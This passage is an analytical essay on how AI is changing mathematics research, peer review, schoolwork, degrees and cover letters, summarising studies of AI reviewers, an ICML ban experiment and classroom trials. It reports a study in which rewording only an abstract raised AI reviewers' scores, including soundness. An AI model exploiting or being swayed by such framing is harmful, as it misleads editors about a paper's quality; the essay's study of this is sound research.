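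Litt accepts that mathematics will lose something. Hard problems used to bring people together, and while working on them people built tools that sometimes mattered more than the answer. If AI supplies the answer directly, perhaps nobody will build such tools. He would still be glad to have a basic question settled for the price of a good dinner, because mathematicians could then ask what the answer explains and what else it leads to.

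Litt's proposed doctorate entirely drops the requirement that students discover something themselves. In Bradford's terms, mastering a proof may be a difficult achievement, but it is a different achievement from finding the proof. The Leiden drafters assign credit for a discovery and responsibility for its correctness to the same person. Under Litt's proposal, a student could be responsible for every line of a proof without claiming credit for finding it.

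## Peer review: catching errors, allocating attention and sustaining a community

Tao expects AI to produce correct, readable papers faster than volunteer referees can handle them. Mathematicians can check their proofs with programs such as Lean, but most other researchers have no comparable tool and rely on peer review to check their work, among other things. An editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who read it, write reports and recommend whether to publish it, usually anonymously and without pay.

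### What a referee's afternoon paid for

Referees look for mistakes and suggest improvements. They also allocate attention and prestige by recommending some papers over others, and hiring and promotion committees count publications as evidence of ability, often without reading them. Reviewing also trains the reviewers, since a doctoral student who criticises someone else's experiment learns something about designing one. Researchers review partly out of a sense of obligation to one another, because their own papers need referees.

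Each of these jobs required an expert to read the paper closely. Experts are scarce, but an editor who got one to spend an afternoon on a paper got all the jobs done together, so nobody had to specify which job the review was for. Papers were also slow to write, which kept the demand for reviews roughly in line with the time researchers could give.

In computer science, where conferences review full papers and often carry as much weight as journals, that balance has gone. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) An obvious response is to let AI do some of the reviewing, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about how well it finds errors and suggests improvements.

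### Finding errors and improving papers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, deliberately compared AI reviews with strong human ones. The 124 draft papers came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review colleagues' work before it goes to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated the human review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no outside tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web searches. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the reviews blind, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion, cited no fabricated sources, and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

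The service tells reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. So the contest covered only finding errors and giving advice. The reviewers didn't have to decide which papers deserved attention, and they were paid for their work rather than returning a favour.

The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, is not persuaded. He objects to having one AI judge another, because AI models reason in similar ways. The former editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a referee would, so he thinks they could not really assess a review's scientific depth. He also points out that no study has tested AI reviews in a normal publishing cycle, where authors must answer every comment. He has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper, and finds it painful to imagine the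 authors having to answer them all.

King and Worthington had anticipated part of this criticism. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge merely favored AI prose, and they checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Those tests address style and accuracy, but they do not rule out that two AI models are wrong in the same way about which criticisms matter. Li is right about the publishing cycle, and King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure how much later revisions improved the papers.

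The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, another AI conference, which received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system wrote them all in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

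Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their biggest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors, followed by 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. They did worse on the other three criteria. Respondents thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors and offer unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent that it had missed points a human would probably have noticed. The most common complaint in written comments was that it judged novelty and significance badly.

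The survey was voluntary, and authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. Still, its results fit poorly with Li's conclusion that authors and reviewers generally say "no" when asked whether AI is better. He praises the trial for its scale but notes that AAAI did not require authors to respond to the AI reviews point by point.

Other researchers have directly measured how well AI finds errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Google's reviewing tool found 26 of 29 errors that human authors had made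 in equations and proofs. Human referees do poorly at this task. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

These benchmarks are much less informative about false alarms. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which about seven matched planted errors. Many of the others may have been fair criticisms of the original papers, but nobody checked. Answering all 51 at 20 minutes each would take authors 17 hours. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, mention a test with less favorable results at a journal founded by AI agents. Referees who worked only from the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

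Litvak also found that combining different models helped a great deal, while running one model three times did not. Editors have always used several referees for the same reason. That safeguard weakens if the referees all consult similar chatbots. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured the overlap between reviews of the same paper as the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter review. At ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0 per cent in the 2026 round to 21.3 per cent in 2027. The number of new problems that a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Overlap was highest between reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written, but it also rose among unflagged reviews.

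The evidence suggests that AI is already better than an ordinary referee at catching identifiable mistakes in the text. Many readers also prefer its advice. Nobody has yet shown that its use leads to better papers, or that three referees using the same AI are as useful as three independent referees.

### A ban on AI, tested

ICML tried to keep human judgement in its reviews by restricting how reviewers used AI, and let researchers study the result. One group of reviewers worked under a conservative policy that banned AI altogether. The others worked under a permissive policy that let them use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

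The organisers took papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random tenth of them (1,686) to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of these and 26.5 per cent of the 15,191 it left under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The organisers also assigned some willing reviewers to a policy at random and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The scores were again almost identical. The only consistent difference was that reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer.

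Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban said they had used AI. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 per cent reported at least one use that it expressly prohibited. A detector classed only about half of a sample of reviews of conservative-policy papers as human-written. ICML used hidden markers in the files to catch 398 offenders who were also authors, and penalised them by rejecting 497 of their submissions. But the markers exposed only reviewers who gave the paper to a chatbot and left the evidence in their text.

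The experiment cannot establish that AI makes no difference to reviewing, because both policies forbade reviewers to hand over their judgement. It compared two rules that reviewers partly obeyed. The ban changed reviewers' behaviour but not which papers were accepted. The detector classed 52 per cent of reviews as human-written for papers under the conservative policy and 37 per cent for those under the permissive one.

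Whether the ban failed therefore depends on what it was for. If ICML wanted more accurate decisions, there is no sign that the ban produced them. If it wanted reviewers to think for themselves, acceptance rates don't measure that, and the experiment did not directly test what reviewers thought or learned. Some reviewers who avoided AI did so for reasons that had nothing to do with acceptance rates. About one in eight said that reviewing was a human activity whatever AI could do, or as one put it, "peer review is the responsibility of peers, and not machines".

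A rule about how people write a review is hard to enforce because the finished review may look the same whether or not they followed it. Those who follow the rule then do more work than those who don't. Among reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 62 per cent mentioned the policy, while those who broke the rules often blamed their workload. Some respondents favoured a complete ban because they thought people would stretch any exception. Others thought unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Kim and colleagues lean towards clearer guidance, open disclosure and lighter workloads. If overwork drives people to break the rules, giving each reviewer fewer papers would probably protect human reading better than another prohibition.

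### Polished prose and the value of a certificate

Referees and editors have always taken some shortcuts, such as treating careful writing as a sign of careful research because it takes effort to produce. The best recent test of this shortcut is by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before review) from January 2018 to June 2024, used a detector to identify abstracts written with AI, and scored the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length.

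Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. In the earlier example of students' essays, AI only weakened a correlation, whereas here the correlation changed sign, so an editor who kept trusting elaborate prose would have been picking the weaker of the AI-assisted papers.

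The study was observational and involved models that are now old. It measured complexity, which is only one part of good writing, though promotional language showed the same pattern. Editors cannot fix the problem by marking down anything written with AI help. By the end of 2025, almost 90 per cent of papers in a large biomedical archive showed signs of AI writing or editing, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, suggests that AI assistance is not simply a marker of poor scholarship. AI assistance has especially helped people who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output, up to 89 per cent, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions.

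AI reviewers are vulnerable to the same shortcut. In June 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording only a paper's abstract, about 3.5 per cent of its text, could raise the scores AI reviewers gave it. Of 80 rejected conference papers, around 38 per cent got significantly higher ratings. These gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 from one model and 0.88 from another. Their soundness scores also rose, although the methods and results were unchanged.

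The main tests used small, cheap models, and wording can sway human reviewers too. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists gave higher ratings to working papers that a language editor had improved. But a human referee who likes the abstract still has to read the methods section, whereas an AI score for soundness apparently depends partly on how the paper describes itself. As *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) points out, a model that scores an abstract can detect a claim of originality without being able to verify it. That matters less at a conference like AAAI-26, where the AI only listed problems for people to consider, than at a journal that uses an AI's score to decide what to publish. Acceptance by such a journal would partly certify that the authors had written an abstract the AI scored highly.

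As AI makes papers easier to polish, reviewers' habit of rewarding polish can do more harm, even if the habit itself doesn't change. Suppose an hour in the laboratory raises the chance of acceptance by 3 percentage points, and an hour spent polishing raises it by 1. Researchers will spend the hour in the laboratory. If AI makes polishing five times as productive, an hour of it adds 5 points, and they will polish first. Bichler and Gopal prove a more general version of this. In their model, a journal encourages substantive work only if the amount its reviewers reward presentation, relative to substance, stays below a threshold, which falls as presentation takes less effort. They suggest that journals commit to disregarding presentation, although this makes selection somewhat less accurate because able researchers in their model also tend to present their work better.

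Editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely on the author's reputation instead. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) gives a simple model of this. Let ρ be the chance that an author's paper is sound, V the value of using a sound paper, D the damage from trusting a bad one, and c the effort of checking. Checking is better than ignoring the paper if ρV > c, and better than trusting it if (1 − ρ)D > c. If V and D are both 10 and c is 2, editors ignore authors whose ρ is below 0.2, check those between 0.2 and 0.8, and trust those above 0.8. If a surge in submissions raises c to 4, they check only those between 0.4 and 0.6. An unknown author at 0.3 is then rejected unread, even if AI has improved their prose, while an established author at 0.7 is accepted without a check.

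### Judging soundness apart from significance

If AI is good at checking papers and worse at saying which ones matter, journals could judge soundness and significance separately. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes this for journals in which AI agents are both authors and reviewers, such as MoltJournal, which he runs. He argues that journals combined the two decisions partly because they had limited space, and that this disadvantaged replications, negative results and small advances. He proposes that journals publish everything that meets the standard of evidence, then use judgements of significance to rank papers and guide people to them.

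A pilot that Bichler and Gopal describe offers some support for applying the idea to human journals. Reviewers scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact, and agreed more about quality than about impact. A journal that separated the scores would at least tell readers which kind of judgement it had made.

Soundness can't be checked purely mechanically, though. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests for defects such as false citations and inconsistent numbers, but omits missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because they are much harder to score. Whether a missing control is fatal depends on what the paper claims and what other researchers in the field already know. Authors would also adapt to whatever the checks rewarded. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) describes researchers so preoccupied with signalling rigour that they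 neglect theory and exploratory work.

Attention would also remain scarce. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study. The studies scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour and lower for novelty and significance. A journal that published all sound work would have to accept many papers like these. Hiring committees could no longer treat publication as much of an achievement, so competition for prestige would presumably move to the rankings.

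### Training and reciprocity

Judging a paper's soundness separately from its significance does not by itself protect training or reciprocity, because those concern the people who review the paper.

If AI checks soundness and senior researchers judge significance, it is unclear what doctoral students would do. Judging significance takes years of reading, and students get some of that experience by checking other people's work. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey worried that relying on AI would erode reviewing skill in the long run. Neither the AAAI-26 trial nor the ICML experiment was designed to detect this effect.

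*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) divides the work differently. AI would check statistics, code and references, while a human reviewer, known by name to the editor, would evaluate the central argument and have to be able to explain the recommendation. Early-career researchers would still replicate some published work by hand as training. This seems a more promising way to teach reviewers than Törnberg's split, but students used to learn from reviews that journals needed anyway. If a journal no longer needs a student to check the statistics, a university has to decide that the exercise is worth a week of the student's time.

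To maintain reciprocity, Törnberg proposes that the people or organisations that operate the AI agents earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend them on submissions. The number of credits required would depend on how much evaluation a paper needs. Someone who submits ten papers would therefore have to supply far more reviewing than someone who submits one. He acknowledges that participants might write superficial reviews, collude or keep newcomers out, and suggests reviewing the reviews.

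Credit schemes for peer review are older than AI agents. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) designs a credit-based journal for human researchers and discusses an earlier scheme called PubCreds, whose inventors already worried about early-career researchers, papers with many authors and overdrafts. The paper also identifies the basic weakness of such schemes, that they reward submitting a review whether or not it is useful. AI makes this much worse because a chatbot can write a passable report in a minute, so credits no longer measure how much time anyone has given to colleagues. ICML already required some authors to review and could reject their papers for misconduct, yet it caught only some of those who broke the ban. Reviewing every review would help, but it would take more expert time unless AI did that reviewing too.

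Another option is to reduce the number of papers. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares the submission quotas and fees that some repositories and journals have introduced. A quota makes authors choose their best work before anyone else has to read it, but it is unfair to someone with an unusually good year. A fee can price some authors out. Neither trains anybody, but a quota might bring the number of papers back to a level human referees could read, so the old exchange of reviews could continue without a ledger.

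One ICML reviewer said they had avoided AI because they liked to think that the people judging their own papers had at least read them and formed their own opinion, and felt it was only fair to do the same in return. A credit system would not capture this reason, because two researchers could each have a chatbot review the other's paper and their credits would still balance.

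## Schoolwork and degrees: learning, and proof of learning

Journals need referees' reports, whoever writes them, but hardly anyone needs another student essay on the causes of the First World War. The teacher already knows the material, and most essays are thrown away. Teachers set essays to make students think a question through, and mark them to find out what the students know. These formative and evidentiary functions are almost the only reasons an essay matters, and an essay written by a chatbot serves neither of them, even if it is better than the student's own.

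### The essay and the knowledge

In *The University As We Know It Is Finished*, published in Persuasion, Nils Gilman, a former associate chancellor of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the term paper no longer works as a way of assessing students. He says that writing one used to require students to sustain an argument over many pages, separate claims from evidence, answer objections, notice what they did not understand, and change their minds when the evidence went against them. The finished paper was a proxy for all this, but a student with a chatbot can now produce a plausible one in twenty minutes.

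In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) model how this changes a student's incentives. In their model, reading and writing both produce knowledge. Writing also produces the essay, which is better if the student knows more. The student values both knowledge and a good essay, and dislikes effort.

Suppose an hour of writing adds 1 point of knowledge and 2 points to an essay's mark, and each point of knowledge adds another half-point to the mark. A student who values knowledge and marks equally gains 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 points from the hour. If the student counts an hour's effort as a loss of 2 points, writing is worthwhile. If AI writes the essay, the student's work no longer affects the mark, so an hour of writing is worth only 1 point and the student stops. An hour of reading that adds 1.5 points of knowledge falls in value from 2.25 to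 1.5 points, which is also less than the effort, so the student stops reading too.

But AI can also explain things. If a chatbot doubles what the student learns from an hour of reading, that hour is worth 4.5 to someone who still writes the essay and 3 to someone who doesn't, and both will read. Whether AI helps or harms learning overall depends on whether students use it more for explanations or for writing their essays, and on how much they care about knowing the subject. A student who cares only about the mark will have AI write the essay as soon as it can write one that's good enough.

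### What employers pay for in a degree

Students earn a degree partly by writing such essays, and employers pay graduates more. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that the median American graduate earns a return of about 12.5 per cent on the cost of college, according to Ithaka S+R, a higher education research and advisory organisation.

Economists have three main explanations for why employers pay graduates more. Under the human capital explanation, students learn things that make them more productive. Under the signalling explanation, which Spence's model captures, employers pay for ability that graduates had before they enrolled. Under the socialisation explanation, years of deadlines, rules and group projects give students habits that employers like, whatever subject they study.

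Governments have reason to care whether degrees make people more productive or only sort them. If degrees only sort people, graduates gain largely at the expense of other applicants. Ithaka S+R cites an estimate that Mississippi could gain more than $376 million a year in tax revenue and lower welfare spending by raising the share of working-age adults with a postsecondary qualification from 42 to 60 per cent. Much of that gain would disappear if the new graduates were no more productive than before.

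Wages alone can't show which explanation is right, since all three predict that graduates earn more. Economists have therefore looked for cases where the certificate changed but the learning did not, or the reverse. John Tyler, Richard Murnane and John Willett (2000) studied the GED, a test that American school dropouts can take to earn the equivalent of a high-school diploma. States had different pass marks, so a score that earned a certificate in one state could fail in another. The certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19 per cent, which looks like signalling, but had no clear effect for minority dropouts. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell (2014) compared students who had barely passed their high-school exit exams with students who had barely failed. The two groups knew about the same amount, and the diploma made little difference to their earnings.

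Carolina Arteaga (2018) found a case of the opposite kind. In 2006 the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia cut the coursework for its economics degree by 20 per cent and for its business degree by 14 per cent, while the quality of its students stayed the same. Wages fell by about 16 per cent for economics graduates and 13 per cent for business graduates, a drop that a pure signalling theory cannot explain. Bryan Caplan nevertheless argued in *The Case Against Education* (2018) that signalling accounts for around 80 per cent of the wage premium, partly because the final year of a degree raises pay much more than the earlier years. However, people who leave just before the end may differ from graduates in other ways.

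Socialisation is the hardest to isolate, because students who take fewer courses miss some of both the skills and the habits. Researchers have found that most of the college wage premium remains when they compare people with similar cognitive test scores. That remaining premium could come from habits that college taught or habits that students already had.

All this research concerned students who had to do most of their coursework themselves. A student who has AI do it receives something like the shortened Colombian degree, except that neither the university nor the employer knows which parts are missing. Finishing also takes less ability and persistence than it did, so the degree is a weaker signal of both. The premium might not fall for years, because employers judge new graduates partly by their experience with earlier ones.

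### Practice scores and exam scores

Most research on AI in education cannot show whether AI caused the results. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026), a Stanford review, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 with strong causal evidence. It concludes that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than those who use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Much of the evidence comes from colleges rather than schools, and none of it yet shows that gains last in the long term.

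Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or with no AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the ChatGPT group solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the group without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a test they took alone. The group with hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than the group without AI, so higher practice scores did not mean that students had learned more.

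Contractor and Reyes tested their own model on 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI. Students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher on another a week later, when nobody had AI. The second difference is just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

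How students used AI seemed to matter a great deal. Graders rated the first essays of students who had AI do the work 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but when the same students wrote alone a week later, they scored slightly below the students without AI. Students who mainly asked AI for explanations submitted ordinary first essays and kept more of their advantage on the tests. These comparisons are only suggestive, because students chose how to use AI and only about seven simply delegated the work.

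The time limit also matters, because most students in the experiment stayed for the full 35 minutes, and those who saved time on writing spent it reading. At home they could have done something else instead. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied homework done under those conditions, following 26,811 secondary-school students in a Chinese county over 30 months. They compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change among students who never used it. Within six months, homework scores rose by 18 per cent and the time spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. About four-fifths of AI users finished their homework so quickly that they had probably outsourced it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams.

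The main doubt is whether AI caused the fall. Students self-reported when they had started using it, and losing interest in school could lead a student both to use AI and to do badly in exams. The estimated loss is also very large for education research, at 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that by a more usual measure. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.1 across hundreds of trials of other educational programmes.

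Walker and colleagues describe a study that does not rely on self-reports. On ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, some problems are easy to paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs and are harder to copy. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. A general loss of interest in school would presumably have affected both types.

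### A tutor that asked questions

The most encouraging large trial, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, put pupils in pairs that shared a device, and led a discussion afterwards. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 per cent.

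Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than those in ordinary lessons, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that estimate. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. The trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of working in pairs and following a new lesson plan.

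Other tutors have done less well. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with 6,997 American middle-school students in which an AI tutor slowed practice without improving later learning overall. In another trial, college students who got the answer and an explanation immediately did better than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. So withholding answers does not reliably make a chatbot a good teacher.

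Teachers can delegate too much as well. In a trial with 193 Turkish teachers, some received a chatbot for preparing lessons. Their students became less motivated and less confident than the other teachers' students, although nobody had told the students about the AI. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among the weaker teachers' students. The teachers had mostly used the chatbot's materials with very little revision.

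David Deming, a Harvard economist, is more optimistic than the Stanford reviewers. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) classifies 49 of 75 studies as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers had hidden bad results, Deming looked at the 14 studies he could confirm as preregistered and found that 9 were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. That is mildly reassuring, but 14 studies are too few to rule out a substantial bias. Other summaries deserve less trust. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, notes that a journal has retracted one such paper, which had concluded from 51 studies that ChatGPT improves learning.

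### Bans, exams and conversations

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students (Education Week, September 2026).

The best argument for a ban is that a child who has never written a paragraph alone can't judge which parts of writing to delegate. In a classroom, where teachers can see what pupils are doing, a ban protects their practice in writing alone and lets the teacher know whose work it is. It does much less for homework, which the Chinese students seem to have outsourced. A complete ban also rules out lessons like those in Sierra Leone.

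Deming thinks the status quo is the worst way to use AI, because most classrooms either allow it without clear guidelines or ban it without a realistic way to enforce the ban. In his example, students in a Brown University course that supposedly prohibited AI averaged 96 per cent on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced a supervised final exam, many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49 per cent. Take-home exams are usually easier, so AI may not explain the whole difference. But students who obeyed the rule presumably scored lower on the midterm than classmates who broke it, much as ICML's honest reviewers did more work than the others.

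Supervised writing, by hand or on a locked computer, makes schoolwork evidence of learning again, but only for work a student can finish in a couple of hours. It leaves out most of what Gilman admired in the term paper, because nobody can research a question, change their mind and write a third draft in that time. Teachers could also supervise the drafting, but a ten-hour essay would take up a quarter of a forty-hour course.

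A supervised exam may not restore learning, even though it gives students a reason to do the work. Students in the Chinese study faced the Gaokao, a closed-book exam that alone determines who goes to which college, and AI users' scores on it were still 18 per cent lower after about two years. If that estimate is even roughly right, the exam still measured what students had learned but did not stop AI use from reducing it. This may be because students misjudge the effect of AI. In the Middlebury experiment, those who had not had access to AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain.

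Gilman wants oral examinations to become one of the main forms of assessment, as Litt does for doctorates, but he says that universities have barely changed. Oral exams need not take more of an examiner's time than essays. At twenty minutes per student, examining 200 students takes 67 hours, and so does marking their essays. But an examiner can mark essays at any hour and without knowing who wrote them. Oral exams lose that anonymity and may favour confident talkers. They also give students no practice in writing, so a university that relied on them would have good evidence of what its graduates understood, but some of those graduates might be unable to write a report.

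Other teachers allow AI and change the task. Ithaka S+R suggests that students should have to explain their choices, test AI's output and revise their work in response to evidence. Gilman would have student teams keep a log of their decisions. Such assignments let students practise with tools they will use at work, and show what they can do with them. But they are poor evidence of what a student knows without AI, and a chatbot can write the log too. Marking only the finished work would be especially unwise. At Middlebury, students who had AI write their first essay would have received the best marks for it, but they showed little or no benefit a week later.

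Schools could combine these methods, using AI for explanations, supervised drafting for practice and a short conversation for the grade. That takes more staff time than setting and marking an essay, because the essay provided both the practice and the grade.

### The multiversity

Universities do much more than teach students and certify what they have learned. In 1963 Clark Kerr, then president of the University of California, coined the word "multiversity" for an institution that did research, trained people for work, awarded credentials, and gave young people a place to grow up. Kerr thought a competent administration could balance these activities without a common purpose, and that a loosely organised university suited a loosely organised society. A degree was what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, because parents, employers and legislators could all support it without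 agreeing on what it was for.

Gilman argues that AI ends this arrangement. Its activities were always in tension, he says, because universities promoted professors for research but asked them to teach, and because credentials were only loosely connected to education. They stayed together because they shared a few ways of passing on knowledge, such as lectures, problem sets and written exams, which required mental effort that was hard to fake. AI can explain a concept to each student at almost no cost, and it can fake the effort. Gilman therefore sees no compelling reason to keep research, teaching and credentials in one place. He expects separate research centres, residential communities and teaching organisations to replace the multiversity, and thinks even the most exclusive degrees may lose much of their value as signals.

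Gilman is persuasive about the exams and lectures, but that doesn't mean the parts should separate, because they shared more than teaching methods. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that research refreshes what professors teach and gives them authority to teach it. Laboratories also take on students as apprentices, and Ithaka S+R counts research apprenticeship among the parts of education that are hardest to automate. It rejects the strongest version of Gilman's claim and prefers to ask whether each activity still strengthens the others.

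Some parts of a university also subsidize others. Suppose a university receives $1,000 from each student on each course. A lecture course with 300 students brings in $300,000 and costs $100,000 to teach. A seminar with 10 students brings in $10,000 and costs $30,000. The surplus from one lecture course covers the losses on ten seminars. If students can get the lectures from an AI service for $50, the university loses the surplus and has to close the seminars or charge $3,000 a place. Research depends on similar transfers. American institutions spent more than $108 billion on research and development in the 2023 financial year, about a quarter of which came from their own funds.

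This complicates Gilman's proposal that universities replace lectures with tutorials and seminars, which he acknowledges will take more professors. The lectures he would abolish now help pay for small classes. Ithaka S+R hopes that AI will save enough on administration and routine teaching to fund more contact between students and staff, but warns that universities could equally keep the savings and offer a cheaper, less substantial education. In that case, students with money would still get seminars and mentors, while the rest would get automated substitutes.

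But cross-subsidies are not obviously fair to the people who pay them. A student who borrows to attend a 300-seat lecture course may be helping to fund a laboratory they will never enter and a seminar they could not get into. While the lecture was the only way to get the teaching and the credential, students had to accept this subsidy. If a cheaper course becomes available, many will leave, and governments or donors who want the laboratory and the seminar will have to pay for them directly. Legislators who were content to fund a university as a whole may be less willing to fund each part separately.

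## Job applications and professional licences: signals of ability and accountability for mistakes

A cover letter gives an employer facts about the applicant, such as which programming languages they know. It also shows that the applicant cared enough about this particular job to spend time writing about it. AI can make the facts clearer, but it makes the letter much weaker evidence of effort.

Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, has been choosing research assistants for 15 years. He told Fortune (2026) that all the best cover letters had come in the previous 12 months. Applicants used to stand out by discussing his research, but now everybody does. So he asks whether they take his course, come to his office hours or try to meet him in person.

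### What a letter was worth

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers advertise short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. On 19 April 2023, the site introduced a tool that generates this letter from the advertisement with one click. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it.

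Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months around the launch. They measured how closely each cover letter matched the job by comparing its words with those of the advertisement, giving more weight to unusual words. Before the launch, letters that matched more closely won more jobs, even among letters by the same worker.

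The study compared changes in the letters of 3,853 workers who had access to the tool with changes in the letters of 14,395 who did not. Access improved tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Many workers with access rarely used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously sent generic letters gained most. Access may also have raised the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5 per cent, but that result did not hold up under further checks.

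Employers also changed how they judged applications. Before the launch, about 7 per cent of applications got a callback, and a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored was associated with a callback rate about 0.49 percentage points higher. Afterwards the difference fell by 52 per cent, to about 0.24 points, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers discounted letters written with the tool by 70 per cent, and even those written without it by 36 per cent. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, became 22 per cent stronger.

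The evidence about employers is weaker than the evidence about letters, because it compares one market before and after the launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, which may explain part of the fall. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, what they paid or how many jobs workers completed, but those totals can't show whether employers were still hiring the same kind of people.

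### Who gains when letters stop working

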